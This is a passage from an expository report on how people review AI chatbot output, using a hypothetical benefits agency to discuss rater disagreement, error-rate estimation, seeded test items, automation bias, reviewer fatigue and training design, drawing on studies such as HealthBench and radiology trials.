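Harvey and colleagues identify five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. All five could occur in the benefits queue. A reviewer who misreads a date makes an error. If the review rules don't say whether an answer must mention deadlines, the rules are ambiguous. A reply to "Can I still claim?" is impossible to judge without knowing when the person's circumstances changed. Whether a curt reply is disrespectful is partly subjective, and reviewers who have claimed benefits may take it differently from those who never have. More practice might reduce misread dates, but it won't clarify the rules or provide missing information about the claimant.

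People often disagree about safety judgements. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to rate 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers discarded 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They compared the crowd's majority verdict with an expert's, and the two differed on 34 per cent of the conversations. Only the expert considered the conversation unsafe in 30 per cent, and only the crowd did in the other 4 per cent.

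If the experts are right by definition, the crowd missed a great deal, but the lopsided result could also mean that the experts had a lower threshold. They belonged to the team that defined the rating guidelines, so they may have been enforcing a policy while some of the crowd reported what troubled them personally. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that it takes more work to separate sincere disagreement from careless rating and badly designed tasks.

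For DIVE, a successor dataset of images, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them, as described in *Whose View of Safety?*. Agreement was only 0.24 on a scale that, like kappa, allows for chance, though the researchers had deliberately favoured images on which earlier raters were split. When a woman and a man rated the same image, the woman had a 55 per cent chance of giving the higher harm score. When a Black and a white rater did, the Black rater had a 57 per cent chance. Both figures are close to 50 per cent, so much of the disagreement must be within each group.

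Rastogi and colleagues also found that raters trained in safety policy often passed images that the more diverse group considered biased. But they had no demographic information about the trained raters, so they couldn't tell whether policy training or personal background explained the difference.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated chatbot replies. They disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements purely to error. The number of errors also depends on which label is treated as correct. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), ambiguous items were roughly nine times more likely than clear ones to be "mislabelled" when each item was assumed to have one correct label for all annotators. When the standard was each annotator's own considered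 judgement, ambiguous items had slightly fewer errors than clear ones. The factor of nine is somewhat circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of the annotations.

A benefits agency has to decide which verdicts it can fairly score. A savings limit has one correct value, so a reviewer who approves a different one is wrong. For tone, the agency can choose a policy and score how consistently reviewers apply it, but a low score then shows that a reviewer departed from the policy, not necessarily that they judged badly. Langer and colleagues similarly say that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can measure how well people detect unfair outputs.

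### Estimating error rates without reference judgements

When several reviewers judge the same items, a statistical method can estimate each person's error rates even if nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 for working out patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label video clips, sets out the procedure. Applied to reviewers, it works like this:

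1. Take a first guess at the correct verdict on each answer, for instance the majority's.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and calculate each reviewer's catch rate and false rejection rate.
3. Use those rates to work out the most likely verdict on each answer again, so that more reliable reviewers carry more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

The third step can overturn a majority. Suppose three reviewers all have A's rates, and two of them reject an answer that the third approves. Before anyone reads the answer, the odds that it is faulty are 20 to 980. Each rejection multiplies those odds by eight, because A rejects 80 per cent of faulty answers and 10 per cent of sound ones. The approval multiplies them by about 0.22, because A approves 20 per cent of faulty answers and 90 per cent of sound ones. The answer then has only about a 22 per cent chance of being faulty.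 If all three reviewers reject it, the chance rises to 91 per cent.

Without further assumptions, the method needs at least three reviewers. Two reviewers' verdicts provide three independent frequencies (how often both reject, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does), but there are five unknowns: two rates for each reviewer, plus the share of answers that are faulty. With three reviewers, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

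*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states that the method assumes each reviewer behaves consistently throughout and that, given the true verdict, reviewers' mistakes are independent of one another. The second assumption fails whenever reviewers share a misconception. If four of five reviewers learnt last year's savings limit and the fifth knows the new one, the method will probably conclude that the old limit is correct and the fifth reviewer is unreliable. The method can therefore fail badly when most reviewers share a mistake, which is when an agency most needs a warning.

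Difficult answers create a similar problem, because they fool many reviewers at once. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) mentions extensions that allow for differences in difficulty, but notes that some ways of fitting the model work poorly when annotations are scarce. In the benefits queue, the estimates of three people's catch rates would be based on only 20 faulty answers, and the agency would have to pay all three to read the other 980. A more basic flaw is that the method assumes every item has one true label, so on subjective questions it counts a sincere minority view as error.

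### Seeded items

A more direct approach is to put answers with known verdicts into the queue without telling the reviewer which ones they are. Natural faults are too rare to rely on. If 2 per cent of answers are faulty, a reviewer has to read about 2,500 to meet 50 faulty ones, and experts would have to check all 2,500 to know which they were. If one answer in every 20 is a seeded fault, the reviewer meets 50 in 1,000 reviews. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual article about software security, recommends measuring the catch rate on seeded faults periodically to check competence and tracking it over time to check vigilance.

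False rejections are easier to find than missed faults. A specialist can reread the 114 answers that reviewer A rejected and find that 98 were sound. A's four misses are among 886 approved answers that nobody has any reason to reopen, so seeded faults are most useful for estimating the catch rate.

The most realistic seeded faults are probably the chatbot's own past mistakes, found by specialists or through complaints. An agency can also create a fault by changing the savings limit or deleting the deadline in a sound answer. Specialists need to agree on the verdict before either kind is used, because an answer they disagree on tests the rules more than the reviewer. The software also has to stop a seeded answer from reaching the public if the reviewer approves it.

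Seeded faults may be easier to catch than real ones. Ghanem suggests dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the system's own faults by their miss rate on faults seeded independently of it. A reviewer who misses 30 per cent of the system's own faults but only 10 per cent of the seeded ones has a ratio of 3, and the seeded test puts their catch rate at 90 per cent when it is 70 per cent on real faults. Ghanem would calculate the ratio separately for each type of fault. That makes sense for benefits answers too, since a reviewer may be excellent at spotting wrong figures and poor at noticing omissions.

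Seeding can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Adding 50 faulty answers to a queue of 1,000 that already contains 20 raises the share of faults from 2 per cent to nearly 7. Reviewers who notice may become more suspicious, which would raise both their catch rate and their false rejections.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test items. The same answer may appear twice, a question about winter heating payments may arrive in July, or the prose may sound like last year's version of the chatbot. Colleagues may tell each other which items are tests. A reviewer who can spot the tests can get a perfect score while skimming everything else. Ghanem advises treating test sets as sensitive and rotating them. For the agency, this would mean retiring items after a few uses, drawing new ones from the current chatbot and withdrawing any affected by a rule change, since the change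 may have made a wrong answer right.

### How much a score can show

Suppose a reviewer catches 45 of 50 seeded faults, or 90 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their true catch rate, calculated with the Wilson score method, is roughly 79 to 96 per cent. If the pass mark is 90 per cent, the reviewer has passed, but the test provides only weak evidence that they catch nine faults in ten. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 85 per cent has about a one in five chance of passing, and one whose true rate is exactly 90 per cent has nearly a two in five chance of failing.

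With a score of 49 out of 50, the lower end of the interval is still just under 90 per cent, so only a perfect score would put the whole interval above that level. A longer test narrows the interval slowly: catching 180 of 200 faults gives a range of 85 to 93 per cent. If one review in 20 contains a seeded fault, a reviewer needs 4,000 reviews to encounter 200 of them, and the rules or the chatbot may change in that time.

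The comparison between A and B has the same weakness, since their catch rates rest on only 20 faulty answers. A caught 16 of them, which is compatible with a true catch rate of about 58 to 92 per cent. B caught 19, which is compatible with a rate of about 76 to 99 per cent. A's d′ could plausibly lie between 1.5 and 2.8. With 980 sound answers, the agency can be confident that B rejects more of them than A does, but it can't yet tell whether B is better at catching faults.

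## How much reviewers differ, and how one reviewer varies over time

Reviewers A and B seemed to have similar skill but different thresholds. Reviewers' judgments can also differ because of their values, meaning what they want from an answer, as with the pair who disagreed about the missing deadline in Hindustan Times. The fourth source of differences is working conditions, which include the time and information a reviewer has, the length of the queue, and whether the reviewer sees an AI suggestion before deciding.

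Researchers need different evidence to identify the effects of skill, threshold, values and working conditions on reviewers' verdicts. They need reference judgements to separate skill from threshold. If two reviewers have noticed the same things and still disagree, the likely explanation is a difference in values. To see the effect of working conditions, researchers have to change them and observe how verdicts change. Most studies can identify only one or two of these four effects.

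### Recognising AI-written text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found a large gap between people on one narrow task. They paid nine freelancers to read the same 60 English non-fiction articles and say whether a person or a chatbot had written each one. Half were by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Four of the freelancers never used chatbots, or used them only for tasks other than writing. These four caught 57 per cent of the AI-written articles but also wrongly flagged 52 per cent of the human ones, which is little better than chance. The other five, who often used chatbots to write or edit, caught 93 per cent of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the human ones.

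Differences in skill explain nearly all of this gap. The averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.1 for the first group and 3.2 for the second, and neither group leaned strongly towards one verdict.

The weaker readers didn't know they were weak. Their confidence averaged 4.0 on a scale from one to five, compared with 4.4 for the stronger readers. An employer would have had trouble telling the groups apart by asking applicants how confident they felt.

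Each reader also had to explain every verdict, and the weaker readers' explanations showed that they had wrong ideas about how chatbots write. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the stronger readers knew which words chatbots overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". The weaker readers also believed that people write more grammatically than chatbots, when the reverse is true.

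Nine people is a small sample, and Russell and colleagues recruited them in a way that made a wide gap more likely. One of the first five freelancers did almost perfectly, so the researchers looked for four more with a similar background. Those people may have been unusually attentive readers of prose before they used a chatbot.

The task also differs from checking benefits advice, where the reviewer already knows that a chatbot wrote the answer, and the words it tends to overuse appear in true and false answers alike. Russell and colleagues did not examine factual accuracy, but their experiment suggests that familiarity with a system can make people far better at recognising patterns in its writing, and that people without that familiarity may feel almost as confident.

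### Physicians grading a chatbot's answers

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to the work of a reviewer. Physicians read a chatbot's reply in a conversation about health and decide whether it meets a written criterion, such as referring an emergency or asking for missing details. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. At least two physicians had graded each case, and they disagreed on 22.5 per cent of them.

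That is more disagreement than it sounds, because the physicians marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time and chance alone would have produced much of their agreement. Their kappa, which corrects for chance, is a little under 0.4. Agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across conversation themes on a score that gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight.

Borgohain and Mariathas then found that the identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. This means that, if leniency follows a normal curve, about two-thirds of the physicians had pass rates within seven percentage points of the average, after adjusting for the criteria they were applying.

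The analysis can show that the physicians differ little in how readily they fail a reply, which is roughly their threshold, but not that they are equally skilled. Two physicians who each fail 23 per cent of replies could fail completely different ones. HealthBench has no verdict independent of the physicians' own, so nobody can calculate their catch rates or tell who was right.

The criterion accounted for another 15.8 per cent of the variation, since replies meet some criteria more often than others. The remaining 81.8 per cent depended on the particular case and could not be explained by the criterion or the physician's general leniency. Suppose one doctor has seen a patient harmed by a drug interaction and marks down any reply that skips the subject, while another cares more about whether the reply would frighten the patient. Their values and specialised knowledge lead them to disagree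 on individual cases, but their overall pass rates may be the same because each is stricter than the other on some cases.

Some of that 81.8 per cent is probably inconsistency within each physician, who might fail a reply on Monday and pass it on Thursday. HealthBench can't separate this from stable differences between physicians, because none of them graded the same case twice.

Missing information made disagreement more likely. Other physicians had separately labelled many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The graders disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases when a conversation left out relevant facts or used ambiguous wording. They disagreed on 13.4 per cent when the only uncertainty was that medicine had no settled answer, about the same as the 13.2 per cent when there was no uncertainty. However, the labels explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in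 disagreement, so most of it would remain even if every gap in the conversations were filled.

HealthBench also tells each physician what to look for, which makes the job easier than it is in a live queue. When reviewers have to decide for themselves what to criticise, they overlap much less. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review at journals in the Nature family, reports an overlap of 3.4 per cent between two human reviewers' criticisms of the same paper, compared with 20.9 per cent for two AI reviewers. A paper has many possible weaknesses and each reviewer mentions only a few, so a low overlap doesn't mean that the human reviewers disagree, and each might well accept the other's points. But reviewers can't act on a problem they don't think of, even if they would have agreed it was a problem when asked.

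### Whether experience predicts performance

An employer without test scores will probably choose reviewers by years of experience or specialism. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined whether these predict how much people gain from an AI system's advice. They analysed the work of 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without an AI system's predictions.

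Without AI, the radiologists' catch rates ranged from 20.0 to 92.7 per cent, and their false alarm rates from under 1 to 18.5 per cent. Most of them read only 30 cases this way, so chance must have widened these ranges. The middle half of the group is less affected by chance, and their catch rates still spanned about 15 percentage points.

The AI predictions made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate. The radiologists gave each abnormality a probability from 0 to 100, and Yu and colleagues measured how far this was from the reference value. With AI, the average error fell by 1.4 points for the radiologist who improved most and rose by 1.3 points for the one who worsened most. Without AI, errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the effect was modest for most radiologists but large enough to change their ranking.

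Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI tools before did not predict which radiologists would gain, either separately or combined in one model. The results were the same with a measure of how well each radiologist ranked diseased images above healthy ones, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

It would be easy to conclude from this that experience makes no difference, but Yu and colleagues tested whether it predicted the benefit from AI, not whether experienced radiologists read X-rays better. Expertise did go with accuracy in *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage*, which reports a trial in which doctors looked for bleeding in the brain scans of 296 patients:

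| Readers | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Share of errors that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors outside radiology | 91.9% | 95.1% | 39% |
| Radiologists | 94.6% | 97.4% | 52% |
| Neuroradiologists | 97.6% | 98.7% | 43% |

The neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and nervous system, improved by one percentage point, which was the smallest gain and too small to rule out chance. But they had few errors left to remove, and the last column, calculated from the other two, shows no steady trend with expertise. The trial therefore fits the finding that expertise is a poor predictor of who benefits from AI, even though more expert readers generally read scans better.

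Earlier researchers often expected weaker radiologists to benefit most from AI, and Yu and colleagues showed how a careless analysis can produce that result. Suppose a radiologist is unlucky on the cases read without AI. They will look weak, and if their luck is average on the cases read with AI, they will seem to have improved. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. To avoid it, the researchers measured each person's unaided skill on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another, and found no reliable link between the two. When they used the same patients for both, a strong but false link appeared. A benefits agency could make the same mistake if it gave a critique tool to its ten lowest-scoring reviewers, because their scores would probably rise even if the tool did nothing.

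Familiarity with AI made a large difference among the freelancers who judged articles, but Yu and colleagues could detect none among the radiologists. The tasks may explain this, because recognising AI prose depends on knowing how chatbots write, whereas someone reading an X-ray can see the patient's lungs and mainly needs to know what disease looks like. The measures of familiarity also differed. The radiologists reported only whether they had used AI tools, not necessarily the one in the experiment, while the stronger freelancers regularly worked with chatbot prose. For a benefits agency, a year spent reviewing its own chatbot's drafts is therefore probably better evidence of a reviewer's skill than a general claim of experience with AI.

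### The same reviewer on different occasions

Studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue, give reason to doubt that a reviewer's score reflects a fixed personal quality. Borgohain and Mariathas cite two studies of breast biopsies. In the first, from 2015, concordance on diagnoses was 75.3 per cent overall but only 48 per cent for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells. In the second, from 2017, pathologists read the same biopsy at two different times. For atypia, they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis 53 per cent of the time.

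The two figures for atypia aren't strictly comparable because the studies measured agreement in different ways. But a pathologist who can't reproduce their own verdict on a borderline case will also disagree with colleagues about it, so some of the apparent disagreement between two experts comes from each one's own inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency could account for 20 to 40 per cent of the case-specific variation in HealthBench. This is a guess by analogy with the biopsies, and confirming it would require a study in which physicians grade the same replies twice.

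A reviewer's performance may also change because the material changes. After the first batch of articles, Russell and colleagues gave their five stronger readers four more batches, in which the AI-written articles came from other models or were deliberately disguised. One reader caught 87, 100 and 93 per cent of the AI-written articles in the first three batches. In the fourth, those articles came from o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, and the reader caught only 17 per cent. In the fifth, the researchers instructed o1-Pro to sound human, and the reader caught none of its 30 articles.

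This reader had come to rely on informal language, such as slang and contractions, as a sign of human writing, and o1-Pro used plenty of both. The reader's false alarm rate stayed below 4 per cent in both batches, so anyone who checked only that rate would have missed the problem. The other four readers caught at least 87 per cent of the AI-generated articles in both batches, although one of them wrongly flagged nearly a quarter of the human articles in the last batch.

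Another reader's accuracy fell earlier, on articles by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. This reader relied heavily on words that chatbots overuse, but had learnt the ones typical of ChatGPT rather than Claude. The share of AI articles they caught fell from 97 to 80 per cent, and their false alarm rate rose from zero to 30 per cent.

Part of the two readers' skill was knowledge of a particular model, which became less useful when the model changed, though neither reader had become less intelligent or careful. A test score is therefore evidence of how well a person reviews a particular version of the system.

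### Anchoring and automation bias

Seeing a machine's suggestion can change a reviewer's verdict within seconds. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the experiment that Tallam described, in which crowdworkers saw an AI model's guess before labelling text. The experiment recruited 410 people. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from New York group discussions about health and Covid-19 vaccination, choosing from a list of 20 themes. Some annotators worked alone, and others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested.

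When annotators worked alone, their majority verdicts matched 40 per cent of GPT-4's suggestions. When they saw the suggestions first, the figure rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI system made little difference. Unaided annotators found the theme that people based their decisions on data in four excerpts, while those who had read GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19. Someone using the labels to plan a vaccination campaign might have drawn the wrong conclusion about what persuades people.

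The suggestions saved no time. Annotators who worked without them took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, and those who saw them took between 66 and 79 seconds, though they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The rise in confidence that Tallam mentioned was less clear in a smaller repeat of the study with discussions from Boston.

Annotators also differed less when they were shown suggestions. All five agreed on 8 per cent of GPT-4's themes without suggestions, and on 38 per cent when the screen had already highlighted those themes.

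It is less certain that this is automation bias, because many of these themes had no single right answer and GPT-4 may sometimes have pointed out one that the annotators had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues assigned each person to one condition, so they measured the average effect of suggestions, not how much any individual changed. Their experiment shows that changing only what the screen shows first can more than double how often people agree with the model.

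Yu and colleagues did have reference judgements, and their results are stronger evidence of automation bias. The radiologists did worse when the AI predictions were inaccurate, both overall and for half of the 15 abnormalities. This happened even though they could see the X-ray each time and had been introduced to the system and shown examples of its predictions before the experiment. Radiologists' years of experience did not predict how AI affected their accuracy.

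People can also trust a machine too little. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* reports a test in which three radiologists checked children's X-rays for a condition where one part of the bowel slides into another. The AI system caught 82 per cent of cases. The radiologists caught 50 per cent without it and 48 per cent with it, so they must have disregarded many of its correct warnings. Yet their false-alarm rate fell from 23 to 7 per cent, which suggests that they readily accepted its negative results.

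Without AI, one radiologist raised false alarms on 45 per cent of the healthy children, compared with 13 and 11 per cent for the other two. With AI, that radiologist's rate fell to about 7 per cent, the biggest change of the three. Changing what the screen showed removed most of a large difference between people. Three radiologists are too few to establish a general pattern, but a similar pattern would be worrying in a benefits queue. If reviewers believed a critique tool when it passed an answer and doubted it when it raised a problem, they would reject fewer sound answers but catch no more faults.

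### When faults are rare

Half of the articles in each batch that Russell and colleagues used came from an AI model, and the physicians in HealthBench judged that replies missed about 23 per cent of the criteria. In the benefits queue, only 2 per cent of the answers are wrong. Signal detection theory predicts that reviewers will behave differently there, because how much an odd-looking answer should worry them depends on how common faults are. An odd-looking answer is probably faulty if half the queue is, but when faults are rare it is more likely to be sound and strangely worded.

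This formula gives the best threshold:

c = ln(ratio of sound to faulty × harm of a false rejection ÷ harm of a miss) ÷ d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that reviewer A had a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false rejection rate of 10 per cent while the agency was adding 50 seeded faults to the queue. The queue then held 980 sound answers and 70 faulty ones, a ratio of 14 to 1. When the seeding stops, 20 faulty answers remain and the ratio rises to 49 to 1, which is 3.5 times as high. The best value of c therefore rises by ln(3.5) ÷ 2.1, or about 0.6.

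If A adjusts by that amount, A's catch rate falls to about 60 per cent and the false rejection rate to about 3 per cent. A now misses eight of the 20 faulty answers instead of four, and wrongly rejects 30 sound answers instead of 98. A is as skilled and careful as before. The change is an improvement unless the agency thinks missing a fault is more than about 17 times as bad as withholding a sound answer. But the agency would still believe, based on its test, that A catches 80 per cent of faulty answers.

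Real reviewers may raise their threshold for rejecting an answer further than the theory recommends. They seldom find out when they have approved a faulty answer, so faults will seem even rarer to them than they are. Boredom could also reduce their skill, as Sterz and colleagues suggested with their example of a person overseeing self-driving vehicles. To distinguish the two effects, an agency could vary the share of seeded faults between weeks and compare the catch rate and the false rejection rate. If both rates fall, the threshold has probably risen. If only the catch rate falls, reviewers are probably paying less attention.

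### Volume and fatigue

AI systems can produce work faster than people can check it, and software companies have been among the first affected. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. By April 2026 the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI.

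By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

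The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. It looks as if reviewers could do only a fairly fixed amount of detailed criticism and gave the extra work a quicker look or none.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely and found nothing wrong. He et al. also found signs that reviewers took care with AI-written changes. These changes attracted about 9 per cent more human comments, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month.

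The researchers found little sign of damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some reassurance, but it does not show whether the reviewers' catch rates fell. Many faults never lead anyone to undo a change, and the AI reviewers may have caught what people missed. He and colleagues warn that these measures overlook defects and long-term problems. Without reference judgements, they could observe changes in working conditions and behaviour but could not measure skill or threshold. The company also changed its tools and approval process during the same period, so it is hard to attribute the change in behaviour to volume alone.

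*‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (Tate and Yang, 2026) reports what managers and experts said at a panel discussion for business students in New Zealand. They said a colleague with a chatbot can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then needs hours to check and rewrite. Reviewers used to do about 20 per cent of the work on a report and now do more than 80 per cent. Sometimes they can't keep up and have to "let it go".

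Tate and Yang report burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover among these experts. When experts resign, less experienced colleagues may replace them, and Tate and Yang expect these replacements to trust AI-written text more and approve it faster. If so, the pressure first affects how an individual reviews and later who does the reviewing. However, the article relies on people's own accounts and doesn't measure workload or mistakes.

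Burnout over months also differs from tiredness within a shift, which neither He and colleagues nor Tate and Yang measured. An agency could compare the share of seeded faults its reviewers catch in the morning and in the late afternoon. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 70 per cent, it would need about 290 seeded faults in each period. If one review in 20 contains a seeded fault, that means more than 11,000 reviews. No single reviewer could complete these quickly. Thirty reviewers could do it with about 390 reviews each, but this would show only the group's average, not which reviewers tire fastest.

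### How far these results apply to chatbot answers

HealthBench is the nearest match to a benefits queue, because qualified reviewers, in this case physicians, judged a chatbot's prose against written criteria. An agency would probably see a roughly similar disagreement rate on questions of judgement, such as whether an answer should have asked for more details. Competent reviewers should agree much more often on factual questions, such as a savings limit. The physicians might also have been more cautious if they had been deciding whether a real person would receive the reply.

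The radiology results transfer less directly. A radiologist looks at the X-ray and treats the AI prediction as a second opinion. A benefits reviewer starts with the AI system's answer, and the independent evidence is on a web page that they may not open. This could make automation bias stronger, since nothing on screen contradicts a wrong answer. But a reviewer who opens the page can often determine whether the answer is right, which a radiologist looking at a faint shadow cannot do. It is therefore reasonable to expect wrong AI output to mislead some benefits reviewers, but the chest X-ray results don't show how large the effect would be.

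The crowdworkers who labelled discussions had no expertise in the subject and no official source to consult. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that experts might resist the suggestions better, and a trained benefits adviser checking a payment rate has far more to rely on than someone deciding whether a speaker sounded hopeful. Reviewers judging tone or completeness are closer to the crowdworkers' position. The software company's developers can undo a bad change the following week, but a claimant who misses a deadline because of a bad answer may have no such remedy, so an agency should be less reassured by the stable figures for undone changes.

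An agency could learn more from a small experiment on its own reviewers than from any of these percentages. It could choose 200 past answers with settled verdicts, about half of them faulty, and ask every reviewer to judge all of them over several sessions. Comparing their judgements with the settled verdicts would separate how well each reviewer tells faulty answers from sound ones from how readily they call an answer faulty. To measure the effect of working conditions, the agency could randomly assign some sessions to be rushed, or to show a critique tool's opinion first. A month later, each reviewer could judge 40 of the same answers again to show how often they contradict themselves. Where two reviewers still disagreed after discussing a case, the agency would have found a difference in values and would need to decide which values its rules should support.

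## How training programmes are built and what they achieve

Training can give reviewers knowledge, correct misconceptions about how chatbots fail, change how strict reviewers are and settle disputes about what an answer should contain. It can't shorten the queue of answers awaiting review or give anyone the authority to reject one. An agency therefore needs to know why its reviewers make mistakes before it designs a course.

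### Designing the course

Training designers call this step task analysis. In the invented agency, specialists collect 100 faulty answers that reviewers approved over the past year and ask what each reviewer would have needed to catch the fault. Suppose 40 answers left out something the claimant needed, 25 gave an outdated figure, 15 cited a page that didn't support them and 10 missed a sign that the person needed a specialist. In the other 10, the reviewer's screen had cut off part of the question. The agency should fix the screen and spend the most course time on omissions. Without this analysis, it might have focused the course on invented facts, which are probably the best-known chatbot error.

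New reviewers then take an entry test, judging 40 answers before any teaching. The results show who can skip the lessons on benefits, and give the agency a starting score to compare with later ones. A low score needn't rule anyone out if the course teaches what they lack.

The lesson on review rules needs good borderline examples. The rule "include the deadline" is easy to apply to an answer that doesn't mention one, but reviewers are more likely to disagree about an answer that says "apply soon" and links to a page with the date on it. The agency has to decide whether that answer meets the rule, write the decision down and show trainees a similar answer that gets the opposite verdict.

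The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* has sensible rules but few examples. It tells public servants to check names, dates, numbers, legal references and quotations against authoritative sources, and warns that links can be outdated, lead nowhere or point to unrelated material. It also tells them to check that the output answers the question in full, but gives no example of an incomplete answer, so a trainee who has never seen an omission may not know how to look for one.

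Trainees also learn where this particular chatbot tends to go wrong, so they can give risky answers more attention. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of whether a pattern of failure is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the chatbot's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it.

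Suppose 12 of the 1,000 answers in the queue concern couples with one self-employed partner, and six of these are wrong. The pattern covers 30 per cent of the 20 faults and has an error ratio of 1, so it is worth teaching. Suppose also that 500 answers contain a sum of money, and 15 of these are wrong. That pattern covers 75 per cent of the faults, but its error ratio is only 0.03, and a warning about it would make reviewers suspicious of 485 sound answers. Stringham and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5, at which the system is wrong one time in three, but they say a lower one may make sense where mistakes are dangerous.

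### Practice and live work

In practice sessions, trainees judge an answer and find out immediately whether they were right and what they should have noticed. Live work rarely teaches them this, because they seldom hear about the faults they miss. The agency's practice items might include these:

- An answer about a heating grant gives the income limit and age rule correctly but leaves out the closing date. The trainee should add the date.
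- An answer gives last year's savings limit, and its link leads to an official page with the current one. A trainee who doesn't open the link will probably miss the error.
- A claimant asks two questions and the chatbot answers only the first. The trainee should answer the second or escalate it.
- An abrupt, oddly worded answer is right in every detail. The trainee should approve it. Without items like this, the course would mostly teach people to reject things.
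- An answer about payment dates is correct, but the claimant has mentioned not eating for two days. The trainee should escalate.

When trainees overlook an omission in a chatbot's answer, telling them "You missed the closing date" teaches them about only one grant. It would be better to have them list what a complete answer needs before they read the chatbot's, then compare their list with a specialist's. They can use the same method on grant schemes the course didn't cover.

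Calibration sessions, in which reviewers compare their verdicts on the same answers, mainly address differences in reviewers' thresholds and values. Everyone should record their verdicts before the discussion starts, because otherwise the most senior person may decide the outcome. If two people can reasonably read a rule in different ways, the agency should rewrite it. A specialist should also bring the official sources, since reviewers can persuade each other of something false.

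New reviewers then work on live answers, and a supervisor rereads everything they approve before it goes out. This shows how they cope with the real software and a growing queue, but it gives little evidence of their catch rate, because 200 live answers will contain only about four faulty ones. The agency also hides known faults, called seeded items, in the queue. These provide more evidence of the catch rate and continue after the supervision ends.

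The whole course might look like this. The hours and pass marks are illustrative and don't come from any study.

| Module | Hours | What trainees do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits and sources | 6 | Answer claimants' questions from official pages, without the chatbot | 18 of 20 right |
| Review rules | 3 | Judge 30 borderline answers and name the rule that decides each | 26 of 30 right |
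| Known failures | 3 | Find the fault in 30 of the chatbot's past wrong answers | 24 of 30 found |
| Practice | 10 | Judge 200 answers, with feedback after each | None |
| Calibration | 3 | Judge 20 answers alone, then discuss them | None |
| Final test | 4 | Judge 100 new answers, of which 40 are faulty and 15 of those are omissions | Catch 34 faults, including 12 omissions, and wrongly reject no more than 6 sound answers |
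| Supervised live work | 10 | Judge 200 live answers and 10 seeded faults | Supervisor's approval |

The final test has a separate mark for omissions because a trainee could otherwise miss six of the 15 omissions and still pass by catching every other fault. Faults are far more common in the test than in the live queue, and people may reject answers less readily when faults are rare. The last practice session should therefore contain only one or two faults, so that trainees see a long run of sound answers before they start live work.

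Reviewers should retrain when the rules, the chatbot or their own performance changes. When benefit rates change, every reviewer could judge ten answers under the new rates before they take effect. When engineers replace the model, specialists could examine 300 of the new version's answers and write a new lesson on its failures. Reviewers would then judge 40 of its answers before approving any live ones. A reviewer who catches fewer than 38 of 50 consecutive seeded faults could go back to practising. A reviewer who catches 85 per cent of faults in the long run would fall below that mark by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

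### Five minutes of training

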